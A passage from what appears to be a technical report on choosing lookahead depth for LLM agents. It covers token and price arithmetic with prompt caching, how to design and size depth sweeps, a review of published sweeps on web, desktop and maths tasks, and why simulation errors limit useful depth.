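The first term counts tokens from the record, which the model reads once for every step it writes. The second counts tokens from the simulated text, which the model reads again at every later step of the same rollout. With a record of 10,000 tokens, steps of 500 tokens, four candidates and k = 4, the model reads 220,000 tokens to write 10,000.

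A rollout with only reasoning can avoid most of this, because the model can write the candidate and everything after it in a single call. That usually isn't possible when the rollout includes actions, because the program has to stop the model after each action and insert a response.

If a world model generates those responses, they also add output tokens. Each line needs k + 1 predicted responses if the scorer's input includes the last outcome, and a response can be longer than the action that caused it. In the training data that *Beyond State Consistency* describes for a simulated web shop, the world model averages about 2,500 input tokens and 350 output tokens per prediction. That paper's planner compares five candidates, so each real step needs five predictions, or about 12,500 input tokens and 1,750 output tokens.

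The paper puts the planner's cost per step at seven times ReAct's because the planner makes seven calls instead of one, but those calls use very different numbers of tokens. Five of them each generate a whole predicted page, while the last reads all five pages and outputs only an option number. Over 200 shopping tasks, the planner raised the success rate from ReAct's 14.5% to 25.5% with the small model Qwen3-8B, and from 19.0% to 26.5% with GPT-4o. Part of that gain may come from choosing among candidate actions, which ReAct doesn't do.

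How much scoring work each extra step of depth adds depends on the scorer. A judge that grades only the end of each rollout runs b × m times per decision at any depth of 1 or more, but reads more when the rollouts are longer. A reward model that grades each step separately grades b(1 + mk) steps. A score computed from the log-probabilities of the generated text needs no extra call.

Tool definitions are easy to overlook. According to Anthropic's *Pricing* documentation (2026), the standard set of browser tools adds about 6,600 tokens to every request. An agent that makes 100 calls in a task would therefore read about 660,000 tokens of tool definitions.

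### How caching removes most of the re-reading

When a model reads a prompt, the server computes intermediate results for each token. These depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts that begin with the same text share all results up to the first difference. Prompt caching stores these results so later calls can reuse them. This helps lookahead a lot because every candidate and rollout at one decision begins with the same record. On a builder's own server, this sharing saves computation but uses memory.

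Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes and twice the normal input price to store it for an hour. Reading it back costs 10% of the input price on most models and less on the newest ones. Five-minute storage therefore saves money after the text is read back once, and lookahead reads it back dozens of times.

The discount depends on how the program arranges its prompts. If the judge's prompt starts with its own instructions, it can't reuse the agent's cache, so the grading instructions should come after the record. Different models can't share a cache, so a small, cheap judge has to read the record without one at least once. If it doesn't then cache the record itself, it can cost more than the large model it replaces. Fresh input on Claude Haiku 4.5 costs $1 per million tokens, five times the price of a cached read on Claude Fable 5.2.

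The stored record may expire if a slow test runs for more than five minutes between steps. If the program sends all four candidate requests at once, none can use results that another is still computing. Sending one request slightly before the others saves money but takes a little longer.

### The price of one task

We can calculate the dollar cost for the six-step task from the first table, with four candidates and one rollout each. The opening prompt has 10,000 tokens, and each step adds 500. The program calls the model once per step and once more to grade each line with a single digit. The example leaves out tool responses and grading instructions to keep the arithmetic short.

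As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. Storing text in the cache for five minutes would cost $10 per million tokens, at the usual 1.25 times the input price. The last column assumes the program stores each piece of text the first time the model reads it, and that every later read comes from the cache.

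| Setting | Output tokens | Input tokens | Price without caching | Price with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 3,000 | 67,500 | $0.66 | $0.26 |
| Depth 0 | 12,000 | 552,000 | $4.90 | $0.81 |
| Depth 1 | 22,000 | 792,000 | $7.22 | $1.35 |
| Depth 2 | 30,000 | 988,000 | $9.10 | $1.79 |
| Depth 3 | 36,000 | 1,138,000 | $10.54 | $2.12 |
| Depth 4 | 40,000 | 1,240,000 | $11.52 | $2.34 |

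At depth 4, the output costs $1.60. Counting only output would miss 86% of the bill without caching and 32% with it. Moving from depth 3 to depth 4 adds $0.98 per task without caching and $0.22 with it, so a depth may look too expensive only because of poor caching.

The comparison with a single pass also depends on what you measure. Depth 4 writes 13 times as many tokens as a single pass, and it costs 17 times as much without caching or 9 times as much with caching.

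If each rollout were pure reasoning and the whole line were written in one call, depth 4 would cost $6.24 without caching instead of $11.52. A judge that wrote 500 tokens of reasoning before each grade would add 12,000 output tokens, or $0.48, whatever the depth, which would double the output at depth 0.

Prices differ between providers in ways that affect the choice of depth. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens, $1 for cached input, $12.50 for cache writes and $50 for output. At those prices, the cached version of the depth-4 task would cost about $3.82. Cached reads would make up 31% of the bill, compared with 10% on Claude Fable 5.2, so long records and many short calls would account for a larger share of the cost on Astra.

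A rollout can also push a prompt over a price threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists double the input and cache rates for prompts of more than 272,000 tokens. If an agent's record is just under that length, OpenAI would charge the normal rate for its candidates and the higher rate for simulated steps that push the prompt over the limit. Anthropic charges the same rate per token for prompts of up to a million tokens on its recent models.

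Tools that a rollout actually runs can cost money too. Anthropic charges $10 per thousand web searches. If every step in the example made one search, the search fee would rise from $0.24 at depth 0 to $0.80 at depth 4, and $0.80 is a third of the cached token bill at that depth. The search results would also enter the record as input. Running code is much cheaper, at $0.05 per hour for each container after 1,550 free hours a month.

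### Tokens, computation, money and time

Computation is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point arithmetic operations. As a rule of thumb, a model needs about two FLOPs per parameter for each input or output token, plus an amount for attention that grows with the length of the text. If a model activates only some of its parameters for each token, only the active ones count. The same number of tokens therefore takes far less computation with a small model than with a large one.

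Suppose a 70-billion-parameter agent used the design from *Beyond State Consistency*, with its 7-billion-parameter world model, and every call had the same length. Each step would take two agent calls and five world-model calls, which need 2 × 70 + 5 × 7 = 175 units of computation. A ReAct step takes one agent call, which needs 70 units. The design would therefore make seven times as many calls as ReAct and use 2.5 times the FLOPs. The wait would be about as long as three calls in a row, because the world model predicts all five outcomes in one batch.

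The time per decision depends much more on depth than on width. If the server has room, the program can run all candidates and rollouts in parallel, but the steps within each rollout must run one after another. Each decision therefore takes the time of k + 1 sequential steps, plus scoring. With m = 1, eight candidates at depth 1 take 16 generated steps per decision, and three candidates at depth 4 take 15. The wide design uses slightly more tokens, but the agent waits for two sequential steps instead of five.

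Holt and colleagues measured both tokens and time. Their planner used 23 times as many tokens as ReAct but took only about five times as long per real step (58.6 seconds versus 11.1), probably in large part because it ran branches in parallel. Of two simpler agents they tested, the one that used more tokens was faster. An agent that only reads facts learned from earlier attempts used 74,419 tokens and took 12.9 seconds per step, while Reflexion, which writes itself a short lesson after each attempt, used 47,190 tokens and took 14.2 seconds.

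Price also depends on speed. Claude Fable 5.2's fast mode runs up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price, while Anthropic halves the price of requests that can wait for batch processing. Batch processing is of little use to an agent with a user waiting, but it suits an experiment that runs hundreds of tasks at several depths, since all the tasks can advance together.

The best unit for measuring an extra step depends on what is scarce. A team that pays a provider should use dollars, and a team with its own servers should use computation or machine time. A team with impatient users may have to rule out some depths on time alone. It's safest to log output tokens, fresh input tokens, cache writes, cache reads and elapsed time separately for every call, by model. Anthropic's API returns the four token counts with each response. The team can then recalculate the cost when prices change. Claude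 Fable 5.2, for example, came out a fifth cheaper than its predecessor for both input and output.

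## Measure accuracy at several depths

A builder can estimate in advance how many tokens each depth will use, but measuring accuracy requires a depth sweep, which means running the same agent on the same problems at several depths.

### What to hold fixed

Only the depth should change during a sweep. Other settings can affect accuracy just as much, so if one of them changes too, a builder can't tell which change helped. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* reports results for GPT-4o on 200 tasks from VisualWebArena, a set of copied websites for testing agents. Deepening the search from one step to five raised the success rate from 32.0% to 37.0%. With the shallowest search, comparing five candidates instead of three raised the rate from 26.0% to 32.0%. With the deepest search, averaging 20 grades from the scorer instead of taking one raised it from 28.5% to 37.0%.

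The model, the prompts, the number of candidates, the number of rollouts and the scorer should stay the same at every depth. If the scorer's formula changes with depth, as the MAXS formula does below depth 3, it's worth repeating the sweep with a simpler scorer.

The limit on real steps should stay the same too, because an agent with many steps left can recover from a bad choice even without lookahead. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Celestia, a program for exploring space. The agent had five steps to travel to Neptune, and its tutorial listed three ways to do it. Without simulation, it tried a keyboard shortcut that didn't work and ran out of steps before it could try the others. When it could test all three on copies of the computer, it saw that only a right-click worked and finished in four steps. With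 a limit of 50 steps, it could have tried all three for real.

The sweep needs both baselines, a single pass and depth 0. For agents that act in an environment, it also needs an "outcome only" setting, in which the agent simulates the immediate outcome of each candidate and nothing after it. Depths 1, 2 and 4 are reasonable next choices, plus one deeper than the builder expects to use, to check whether accuracy declines. In a six-step task, depths above 5 add nothing.

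Logging tokens by stage also helps. In *DeepLook* (2026), a method that branches when the model is uncertain, rollouts took 23.65% of the generated tokens on a set of competition mathematics problems, and evaluating them took another 23.58%. A builder who logged only the total would not know that using fewer tokens for evaluation could save about as much as shortening the rollouts.

Deeper rollouts also give the scorer more text, which might change its choices regardless of what the text contains. Chen and Chen tested this by swapping simulations between candidates, so each candidate came with a plausible outcome that belonged to another. This lowered the share of correct single decisions by 5.2 to 8.2 percentage points compared with no simulation. Over whole games, Qwen-27B's solve rate was 14.2 points lower with swapped simulations than with matched ones. A builder can run the same check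 at each depth. If swapping the rollouts makes no difference, the scorer isn't using their content.

### Single decisions or whole tasks

The sweep that needs the least compute stops the agent at fixed points and asks it to choose among the same candidates at every depth. Chen and Chen used this design in ALFWorld, with four candidates per decision, one of them impossible in the current state. Because the choices were the same in every condition, they could compare the conditions decision by decision.

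However, such a test can miss effects that build up over a task. Simulation barely changed Qwen-27B's single decisions but clearly helped it over whole games, where the agent chose among its own proposals and each choice affected what came next. In those games, simulation reduced its repeat visits to places from 39% to 32%. A sweep over single decisions would have made this useful setting look ineffective. Single decisions are good for finding faults in a simulator or scorer, but the choice of depth should be based on results from whole tasks.

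### How many problems a sweep needs

Suppose two depths run on the same n problems, and q is the share of problems that exactly one of them solves. When the difference in accuracy is small, its standard error is about

√(q / n).

Running every depth on the same problems greatly reduces the number of problems needed. If two depths differ in correctness on 10% of the problems they share, a gain of 2 points needs about 1,000 problems to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. If each depth ran on separate problems, with accuracy near 60%, the standard error would be √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / n), and the same gain would need about 4,800 problems per depth. Both counts are minimums, because a true gain of 2 points would still fall short of the threshold about half the time.

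Results also vary between runs because the model samples its text. Nguyen and colleagues ran every setting three times, and the standard deviation between runs reached 4.0 points on their main set of tasks. More runs reduce this noise but don't show whether a result would hold for other tasks. On 169 scientific software tasks, they compared agents with and without simulation. When they tested only the three runs' totals, the gains for Qwen3.8-27B looked convincing at two of three depths, with p-values of 0.013 and 0.001 (the probability of a gap at least that large if simulation had no effect). Tests that also allowed for variation between tasks gave p-values of 0.11 to 0.20, so Nguyen and colleagues did not count the gains as significant.

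With too few runs, a sweep can't rank the depths. Holt and colleagues tested their planner at settings from outcome only to depth 2 and chose depth 2, but their sweep gives no reason to prefer any of these depths. On one ALFWorld task, where 0 is random play and 100 is expert play, depth 2 scored 21 with an interval of ±229. Outcome only scored 5.5 ± 6.35, which is exactly the 95% interval for two runs that score 5 and 6. On another ALFWorld task, outcome only had the highest average.

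### MAXS from three to six steps

Zhang and colleagues report both accuracy and tokens at several settings of MAXS, which few others do. They ran one sweep on MathVista, a set of 1,000 mathematics and science questions that involve images. Accuracy levelled off at 85.3% to 85.8% after four lookahead steps, while tokens rose from 20.5 million at four steps to 30.7 million at six. They conclude that four steps is the best setting.

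Accuracy at depths of four to six steps ranges from 85.3% to 85.8%, a difference of five questions. Each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the sweep can't show which of these depths is most accurate. The case for four steps is that it does about as well with less compute.

The second sweep used 6,728 problems from OlympiadBench, a collection of competition and exam problems in mathematics and physics. Accuracy rose from 37.5% at three "rollout steps" to 48.4% at four, then fell. Token use grew from 332 million at three steps to 564 million at five and 661 million at six.

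The OlympiadBench sweep may have varied width instead of depth, so it may not show that lookahead can go too deep. Zhang and colleagues don't define how rollout steps differ from lookahead steps, but in their algorithm "rollout size" is the number of candidates and "lookahead size" is the number of simulated steps.

The token counts fit that reading. Token use is almost exactly proportional to the setting, at 111, 113 and 110 million tokens per rollout step for three, five and six steps. Width would produce this pattern, because each extra candidate adds its own rollout. If the setting were depth, token use should grow less than proportionally, because writing the candidates takes tokens even at depth 0.

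Oddly, token use on MathVista is also proportional to the number of lookahead steps, at 5.1 million tokens per step. This proportionality would make more sense if the four steps included the candidate itself, but Zhang and colleagues' formula counts only the steps after it.

The score of 37.5% at three rollout steps is also hard to explain. It is lower than the 42.94% MAXS scored on the same benchmark without lookahead, and the 41.57% of a single pass. With 6,728 problems, chance can't account for a drop of more than 5 points from the no-lookahead score. Either lookahead helps at the standard depth but does serious harm at a slightly shallower one, or the sweep differed from the main experiment in some other way.

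Neither sweep includes depths 1 and 2, so they can't show whether a much cheaper rollout would have achieved most of the gain.

The token units are also unreliable. Zhang and colleagues define their token figures as averages per solution, but they report 26.7 million for a single pass, far too many for one answer. The figures are more likely to be totals, but those don't fit together either. At four steps, MathVista used 20.5 million tokens, and OlympiadBench would have used about 445 million if tokens were proportional to steps. The reported figure for all five benchmarks is 986 million, which leaves about 520 million for the 1,400 problems in the other three. That is about 370,000 per problem, compared with 20,500 on MathVista. Only ratios within a single chart or table are safe to use.

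### Turning lookahead off

Comparing an agent with and without lookahead shows whether lookahead helps, but not how deep it should be. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison for MAXS, and Xu and colleagues for φ-Decoding. The table gives average accuracy over five benchmarks for MAXS and six for φ-Decoding. The last column compares the agent with lookahead to the agent without it.

| Method and model | Single pass | Without lookahead | With lookahead | Cost ratio |
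|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAXS, MiMo-VL-7B | 52.93% | 58.50% | 63.46% | 4.0 (tokens) |
| MAXS, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.21% | 33.41% | 42.85% | 2.3 (tokens) |
| φ-Decoding, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44.91% | 56.55% | 59.53% | 5.1 (FLOPs) |
| φ-Decoding, Mistral-7B | 40.65% | 41.48% | 47.57% | 3.0 (FLOPs) |

Lookahead raised average accuracy in all four cases, by 3.0 to 9.4 points. The gain was largest on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where the agent without lookahead did worst relative to a single pass. That agent used 26 times as many tokens as a single pass and was 1.8 points less accurate. Part of the 9.4-point gain therefore offset a loss caused by the rest of the method, and the agent with lookahead was 7.6 points more accurate than a single pass.

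φ-Decoding with Mistral-7B shows the same effect on ReClor, a set of logical reading questions. A single pass scored 52.2%, the method without foresight scored 42.4%, and the full method scored 58.2%. Without ReClor, the average gain from foresight on Mistral-7B would be 4.2 points instead of 6.1. With LLaMA-3.1-8B, by contrast, 11.6 of the 14.6 points gained over a single pass came before any simulation.

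These comparisons also change the scorer. Without foresight, φ-Decoding chooses steps by the model's confidence in the step itself. MAXS computes all three of its scores from simulated steps, so an agent without lookahead needs another way to choose. A better scorer for the condition without lookahead might reduce the measured gain. To isolate the effect of simulation, a builder needs a scorer that also works at depth 0, such as a prompted judge or a process reward model.

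The FLOPs are approximate. Xu and colleagues multiply the number of output tokens by six times the number of parameters, the usual rule for training, rather than twice. The choice of multiplier doesn't affect the ratios, but leaving out input tokens might, since lookahead changes how much text the model processes.

### Web agents

The tree search on VisualWebArena counts the candidate as its first step, so its depths of 1, 2, 3 and 5 correspond here to outcome only and depths 1, 2 and 4. With five candidates per state, the results on 200 tasks were:

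| Setting | Success rate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 24.5% | 49 |
| Outcome only | 32.0% | 64 |
| Depth 1 | 35.0% | 70 |
| Depth 2 | 35.5% | 71 |
| Depth 4 | 37.0% | 74 |

The success rate never falls, but the later gains are only one and three tasks. The sweep doesn't include depth 0, so the jump from 49 to 64 tasks combines the benefits of choosing among candidates and of seeing where they lead.

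The search could examine at most 20 states at a time. The outcome-only setting needs at most six (the current page and five results), but from depth 1 onwards the full tree has at least 31, so the search couldn't cover all of it. The deeper settings spread the same 20-state maximum over longer paths. This limit keeps model calls to at most about 20 times those of a single pass, but it also means the sweep doesn't measure how well a deeper search would do without the limit.

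The gain from deeper search can also vary between tasks, which an average can hide. On the full benchmark of 910 tasks, the deepest search raised success from 34.2% to 42.3% on easy tasks (up to three actions for a person), from 12.7% to 22.2% on medium tasks (four to nine actions), and from 10.2% to 14.9% on harder tasks. The paper suggests that a depth of five actions suits medium tasks particularly well. A builder whose tasks vary in length should plot a separate curve for each group.

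This agent tried its actions on working websites, so its rollouts contained no prediction errors. WebDreamer, from *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), instead asks a model to predict how a page will change. On Online-Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites, WebDreamer with GPT-4o solved 37.0% of tasks, compared with 26.0% for a single pass. The paper also varied the number of simulated actions from one to three, which correspond here to outcome only, depth 1 and depth 2. All three settings beat the single pass, but the gain was smaller at depths 1 and 2 than with outcome only.

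Gu and colleagues also tested depth 0, which ranks candidates without simulation, on shopping tasks from VisualWebArena. It helped a little, but much less than the full method. On VisualWebArena, WebDreamer took 2.0 to 2.8 times as long as a single pass, while the tree search took 9 to 12 times as long.

Success kept rising with depth for the agent that saw real pages but fell back for the one that saw predicted pages. Prediction errors may explain this by limiting the useful depth, but the two agents also differ in their search methods, scorers and tasks.

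### Desktop agents with predicted and real futures

Nguyen and colleagues compared both kinds of rollout within one agent. On 360 everyday desktop tasks, the agent proposed three actions at each step, and the same model judged them. Before judging, it saw no simulation, a text prediction of what would follow, or real screenshots from copies of the computer. The copies were accurate: fewer than 1% of their states differed from the live computer. The agent also had a tutorial for each task. These are the average success rates of Qwen3-VL-32B over three runs:

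| Setting | Limit of 15 steps | Limit of 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 47.8% | 51.7% |
| Depth 0 | 51.7% | 57.4% |
| Predicted text, outcome only | 47.8% | 54.0% |
| Predicted text, depth 1 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Predicted text, depth 2 | 47.2% | 52.3% |
| Real screenshots, outcome only | 49.4% | 57.5% |
| Real screenshots, depth 1 | 51.6% | 57.7% |
| Real screenshots, depth 2 | 50.5% | 58.0% |

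Choosing among candidates added 3.9 and 5.7 points over a single pass. Simulation added no measurable gain beyond that, even when it was almost perfectly accurate. If the single pass had been the only baseline, real screenshots would have appeared to add up to 6.3 points.

The other two models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.8-27B, gave similar results. Across the six combinations of model and step limit, predicted text did best in the outcome-only setting in four and at depth 1 in two. With real screenshots, depth 1 did best under the 15-step limit for every model, and depth 2 did best under the 50-step limit. The differences are small, so this pattern may be a coincidence.

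The tutorials matter a great deal. Nguyen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment without them, again with Qwen3-VL-32B. The table shows the change from depth 0, in percentage points.

| Rollout | Limit of 15 steps | Limit of 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| WebDreamer, outcome only | −2.4 | −0.4 |
| WebDreamer, depth 1 | −3.7 | +0.1 |
| R-WoM, outcome only | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| R-WoM, depth 1 | +1.1 | +2.0 |
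| Real screenshots, outcome only | +0.9 | −0.6 |
| Real screenshots, depth 1 | +4.2 | +3.2 |

With real screenshots, showing the agent only the immediate outcome barely changed its success rate, but showing it one more step raised the rate by 3 to 4 points. A builder who tested only the immediate outcome would have concluded that lookahead didn't work.

Under the 15-step limit, a deeper rollout made WebDreamer slightly worse and R-WoM slightly better. Both predict the future as text, but they score it differently. WebDreamer simulates several futures per candidate and grades each one separately as failed, on track or complete, while R-WoM simulates one future per candidate and ranks the candidates together. A depth that suits one scorer may therefore not suit another, although most of the changes with depth were within the variation between runs.

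Lookahead beat depth 0 in WebDreamer's tests on shopping websites, but not on these desktop tasks, which also used a different model. So the best depth published for one agent is only a starting point for another agent's sweep.

### Settings that only look like depth

Several published settings can be mistaken for lookahead depth. φ-Decoding, for example, has minimum and maximum "foresight step numbers", often 4 and 8. In its algorithm, these control how many real steps use lookahead before the model finishes the answer normally, not how far each rollout goes.

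*Mind-Studio* looks ahead 8 or 16 video frames, depending on the game, but the agent holds a single action throughout, so this lookahead is outcome only by the definition used here. The system also chooses the number of frames by how well the simulator predicts the player's position, which may not be the number that gives the best game score.

With GPT-4o, *WebOperator* solved 42.7% of tasks on the WebArena benchmark with a total budget of 10 search steps and 54.6% with 20. The increase can't be attributed to depth, because the extra steps can go into longer paths, more alternatives or backtracking.

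Comparisons between models don't isolate depth either. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructs the moves that different LLMs considered while playing a board game. Models that considered more alternatives won more often, and once the analysis accounted for this, search depth did not predict win rate. But the models also differ in skill and chose their own depth, so this result can't show what would happen if one of them searched deeper.

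### The published sweeps side by side

| Agent and tasks | Model | Depths tried | Best depth | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAXS, MathVista | MiMo-VL-7B | 3 to 6 | 4, then level | 1.5 times the tokens from 4 to 6 |
| MAXS, OlympiadBench | MiMo-VL-7B | 3 to 6, possibly width | 4 | 2.0 times the tokens from 3 to 6 |
| Tree search, VisualWebArena | GPT-4o | Outcome only, 1, 2, 4 | 4 | Up to 20 times the model calls of a single pass |
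| WebDreamer, Online-Mind2Web | GPT-4o | Outcome only, 1, 2 | Outcome only | 2.0 to 2.8 times the time of a single pass, measured on VisualWebArena |
| Desktop agent with tutorials, predicted text | Three Qwen models | Outcome only, 1, 2 | No clear gain over depth 0 | – |
| Desktop agent with tutorials, real screenshots | Three Qwen models | Outcome only, 1, 2 | No clear gain over depth 0 | Three extra virtual computers per task |
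| Desktop agent without tutorials, real screenshots | Qwen3-VL-32B | Outcome only, 1 | 1 | Three extra virtual computers per task |

The table reports resource use in different units and against different baselines, so the figures can't be ranked. Only the MAXS rows give tokens at more than one depth, which a builder needs to calculate how many tokens each extra step adds. The table has no coding agents, although tests and sandbox snapshots would make them well suited to a depth sweep.

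## Find out why deeper lookahead stops helping

Most published accuracy curves level off or fall within a few steps, and the curve alone doesn't explain why. The deeper steps may add no new information, the simulation may have become inaccurate by then, or the scorer may be ranking candidates on the wrong basis. If the deeper steps add nothing new, the builder should stop adding depth. If the simulation or the scorer is at fault, fixing it could make the same depth worthwhile.

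### When little is left to see

A rollout can improve a decision only if it reaches a consequence that the scorer hadn't already taken into account. Wang and colleagues prove that the loss from missing such a consequence has no upper limit. Suppose a scorer without rollouts rates action a above action b. They construct a task in which each action leads to a state with only one available action, which gives a reward of zero after a and M after b. The agent takes a and misses the reward M, which can be any size.

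A wider beam search fails in a similar task. For a beam that keeps B partial solutions, the task offers B + 1 worthless actions that each score 1 and a good action that scores 0. The beam drops the good action at the first step. Simulating one step past each candidate reveals the reward M, so an agent at depth 1 makes the best choice if its simulation and rewards are exactly right.

Wang and colleagues then put the rewards just out of reach. Their task is a series of choices, and the good option at each one pays off one step later than the rollout can see. The two options look equal, and a bad tie-breaking rule picks the worthless one every time. Over a task of T steps, the agent loses at least

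R_max · ⌊(T − 1)/(k + 2)⌋,

where R_max is the largest reward for a single step and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Their own formula has k + 1 in the denominator, because this proof counts the candidate as the first simulated step. (Their proof about one-step lookahead does not.) The first row of the table gives the result for a task of 13 steps, in units of R_max.

| Task | Outcome only | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
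|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong choice loses one reward | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| The first wrong choice is permanent | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

The diminishing returns in the first row come from the task's design, which gives the agent a fresh start after each mistake. In the second row, the first choice is permanent, and the good path gives a reward of R_max at every step once the rewards begin. The loss is R_max · (T − k − 1), so each extra step of depth reduces it by only R_max.

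Worst cases like these show that any depth short of the end fails on some task, but not how often such tasks occur or how far away the consequences usually are. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, identify features of the rewards and the environment's responses that limit the loss from shallow planning when the model is accurate. (MDPs, or Markov decision processes, are the standard mathematical form of a step-by-step decision problem.) The benefit of lookahead also depends on the scorer. If the scorer already gave the exact chance of success after each candidate, rollouts would add nothing.

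LLMs seem to be far from that in tasks where each step builds on the one before. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to predict a model's final answer from its internal activations while it was still reasoning. One task was to decide whether a digit occurs an odd or even number of times. The predictions' accuracy stayed near chance until the model had counted the last digit, then passed 90%. In simpler tasks, the early activations held a rough hint of the answer. This is indirect evidence about scorers, but it suggests a model's confidence at depth 0 may carry little information about a late result.

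Research on energy storage has names for the point where looking further ahead stops mattering. *How long is long enough?* (2024), which deals with when to charge and discharge storage, calls a planning period a forecast horizon if nothing that happens after it can change the present decision. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling across Data Uncertainty, Battery Design* (2026) defines the effective planning horizon as the length beyond which more information doesn't raise profit, even if the information is perfect, and treats the best horizon under uncertain forecasts as a separate quantity. Builders of LLM agents need to make the same distinction between perfect and predicted rollouts, because performance can level off at depth 3 with perfect rollouts and at depth 1 with predicted ones.

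One way to test whether looking further ahead still changes the agent's choices is to save a few hundred decisions with their candidates, rerun them at each depth with the most accurate simulator available, and count how often the choice changes. If the agent picks a different candidate at depth 3 than at depth 2 in only 2% of decisions, the extra step can improve at most 2% of them. That may still matter in a long task, since a 2% chance of a change at each of 20 decisions gives a 33% chance of at least one change. The test should also run a few steps past the depth where the choices seem to settle, because they can change again. In the train ticket example, the agent made the same choice at depths 0 and 1 and reversed it at depth 2.

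A rollout can also add little when the agent already has the same information from another source. This may be why real screenshots helped Nguyen and colleagues' desktop agent only when it had no tutorial. The tutorial probably already described what the rollout would have shown.

### When the simulation drifts

In a simulated sequence, each predicted state becomes part of the input for the next prediction, so an early error affects everything after it. *Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in ALFWorld, using Qwen3-8B as a world model trained to predict the next observation from the current state and an action. If the model leaves an object out of one predicted state, it is unlikely to restore the object later in the rollout.

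They broke the predicted and true states into individual facts and compared them with an F1 score, which is high only if most predicted facts are true and most true facts appear in the prediction. The score fell as the rollouts got longer, while the agent's success rate peaked at three imagined steps. Their count includes the action the agent is about to take, so the peak is at depth 2 by this report's count. Unlike most agents in this report, this one imagines a single future and reconsiders its action in light of it, instead of comparing several candidates.

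The test set had only 140 games, which gives each success rate a standard error of about 3 to 4 points, so the true peak could easily be one step away from the measured one. The falling F1 score also may not have caused the falling success rate, since a longer imagined future gives the agent more text that could confuse it. In a different experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the agent the same and changed only the world model, which gives better evidence that the simulator matters. The agent without extra training succeeded less often with DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model not trained on ALFWorld, than with the small Qwen and Llama models.

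*HaM-World* (2026) isolates depth more cleanly, in simulated control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. It kept the trained world model fixed and changed only the number of actions the planner simulated. The best number was between 6 and 14 in all four tasks. With 20 actions, three of the four results were 8.8% to 85.8% worse than with the standard 6, and planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long. These specific depths don't carry over to language agents, whose steps are much larger.

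A rollout can also go wrong because the model chooses later actions badly, even if it predicts their results well. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) reports that correctness fell for every model when it had to give the next three actions instead of one.

### When longer rollouts correct an error

Errors don't always grow with distance, though. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) used a puzzle in which n red and n blue checkers swap sides on a one-dimensional board, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The prompt explained the best strategy, so most of the models' errors were in updating the board. A typical o4-mini error was losing one checker from a long row of the same colour.

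Pushkin and Abbé asked the models either for one move and the resulting board or for eight moves and boards in a row, which is depth 7 here. With 13 checkers per side, the eight-step rollouts made both o4-mini and GPT-5.2 more accurate on their hardest steps, but made o4-mini slightly less accurate on easy steps. Their explanation is that a wrong board leads to contradictions a few moves later, and the model can notice these and correct itself before it answers.

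o4-mini tended to become less accurate the further ahead it predicted, whereas GPT-5.2 usually stayed right if its first step was right. For GPT-5.2, where the rollout started mattered more than how far ahead the model predicted. With 15 checkers per side, the model got its hardest step right 50% of the time when the rollout started at that step, 74% when it started one step earlier, and 100% when it started two steps earlier.

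Their full method, LEAD, first samples several independent predictions of the next step and accepts the step if they all agree. Otherwise, it runs eight-step rollouts from the current and previous states, discards any that contradict moves already made, and chooses the step by a vote among the rest. With 11 checkers per side, o4-mini solved every puzzle whether or not the rollouts extended past the step in question. With 13 per side, it solved 76% with the full rollouts and 28% with shortened ones. An average over easy and hard steps could hide both the benefit and the harm of lookahead, so it is better to split the results by how often the agent gets each step right without it.

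### How to test the simulator

The clearest test is to keep the agent and scorer fixed and change only where the rollouts come from. *Mind-Studio* suits this test because every simulator fills in the same kind of table of possible futures and the same planner reads it. A builder can use this setup to compare predicted and real futures at each depth. If accuracy keeps rising with depth when the futures are real but falls when they are predicted, the simulator is limiting the useful depth.

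If the real environment can't be copied, you can still test the world model on recorded runs. First, you give it the initial state and the recorded actions, let it predict several steps, and check the predicted facts that would affect a choice. Then you repeat the test, supplying the true state before every prediction. If the predictions are good only in the second test, accumulated errors are the problem. If they are poor in both, the world model isn't accurate enough even for a single step.

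The remedy depends on the cause. For a world model that doesn't follow the environment's rules, *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes WALL-E, a system that learns the real rules and uses them to correct the model. This recovered much of the value that planning had lost. For errors that accumulate, *World Models* (2026) discusses short rollouts that start from real states, and models that predict in larger steps, so they need fewer predictions to cover the same time. For an LLM agent, a larger step might be "book the hotel" instead of each click on the booking page. It can be hard to decide where each large step should end. Some parts of a task are also easier to predict than others, so *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) sets the depth in each state according to how much error the model is likely to accumulate around it.

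### What the error bounds predict

*Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) contains a simple bound on how far simulation errors can distort an estimate. Let ε be the largest error in the predicted probabilities for a single step, and let each step pay between 0 and 1. For a rollout of depth k, the estimated value is off by at most

ε · k(k + 1)/2.

This is 3ε at depth 2 and 15ε at depth 5. It grows faster than linearly with depth because once a simulation leaves the true path, it can get every later reward wrong too.

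A deeper rollout also relies less on the scorer, however, since more of the future is simulated and less is estimated. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, put both effects into one formula. With h = k + 1 simulated actions, including the candidate, the agent falls short of the best possible result by at most

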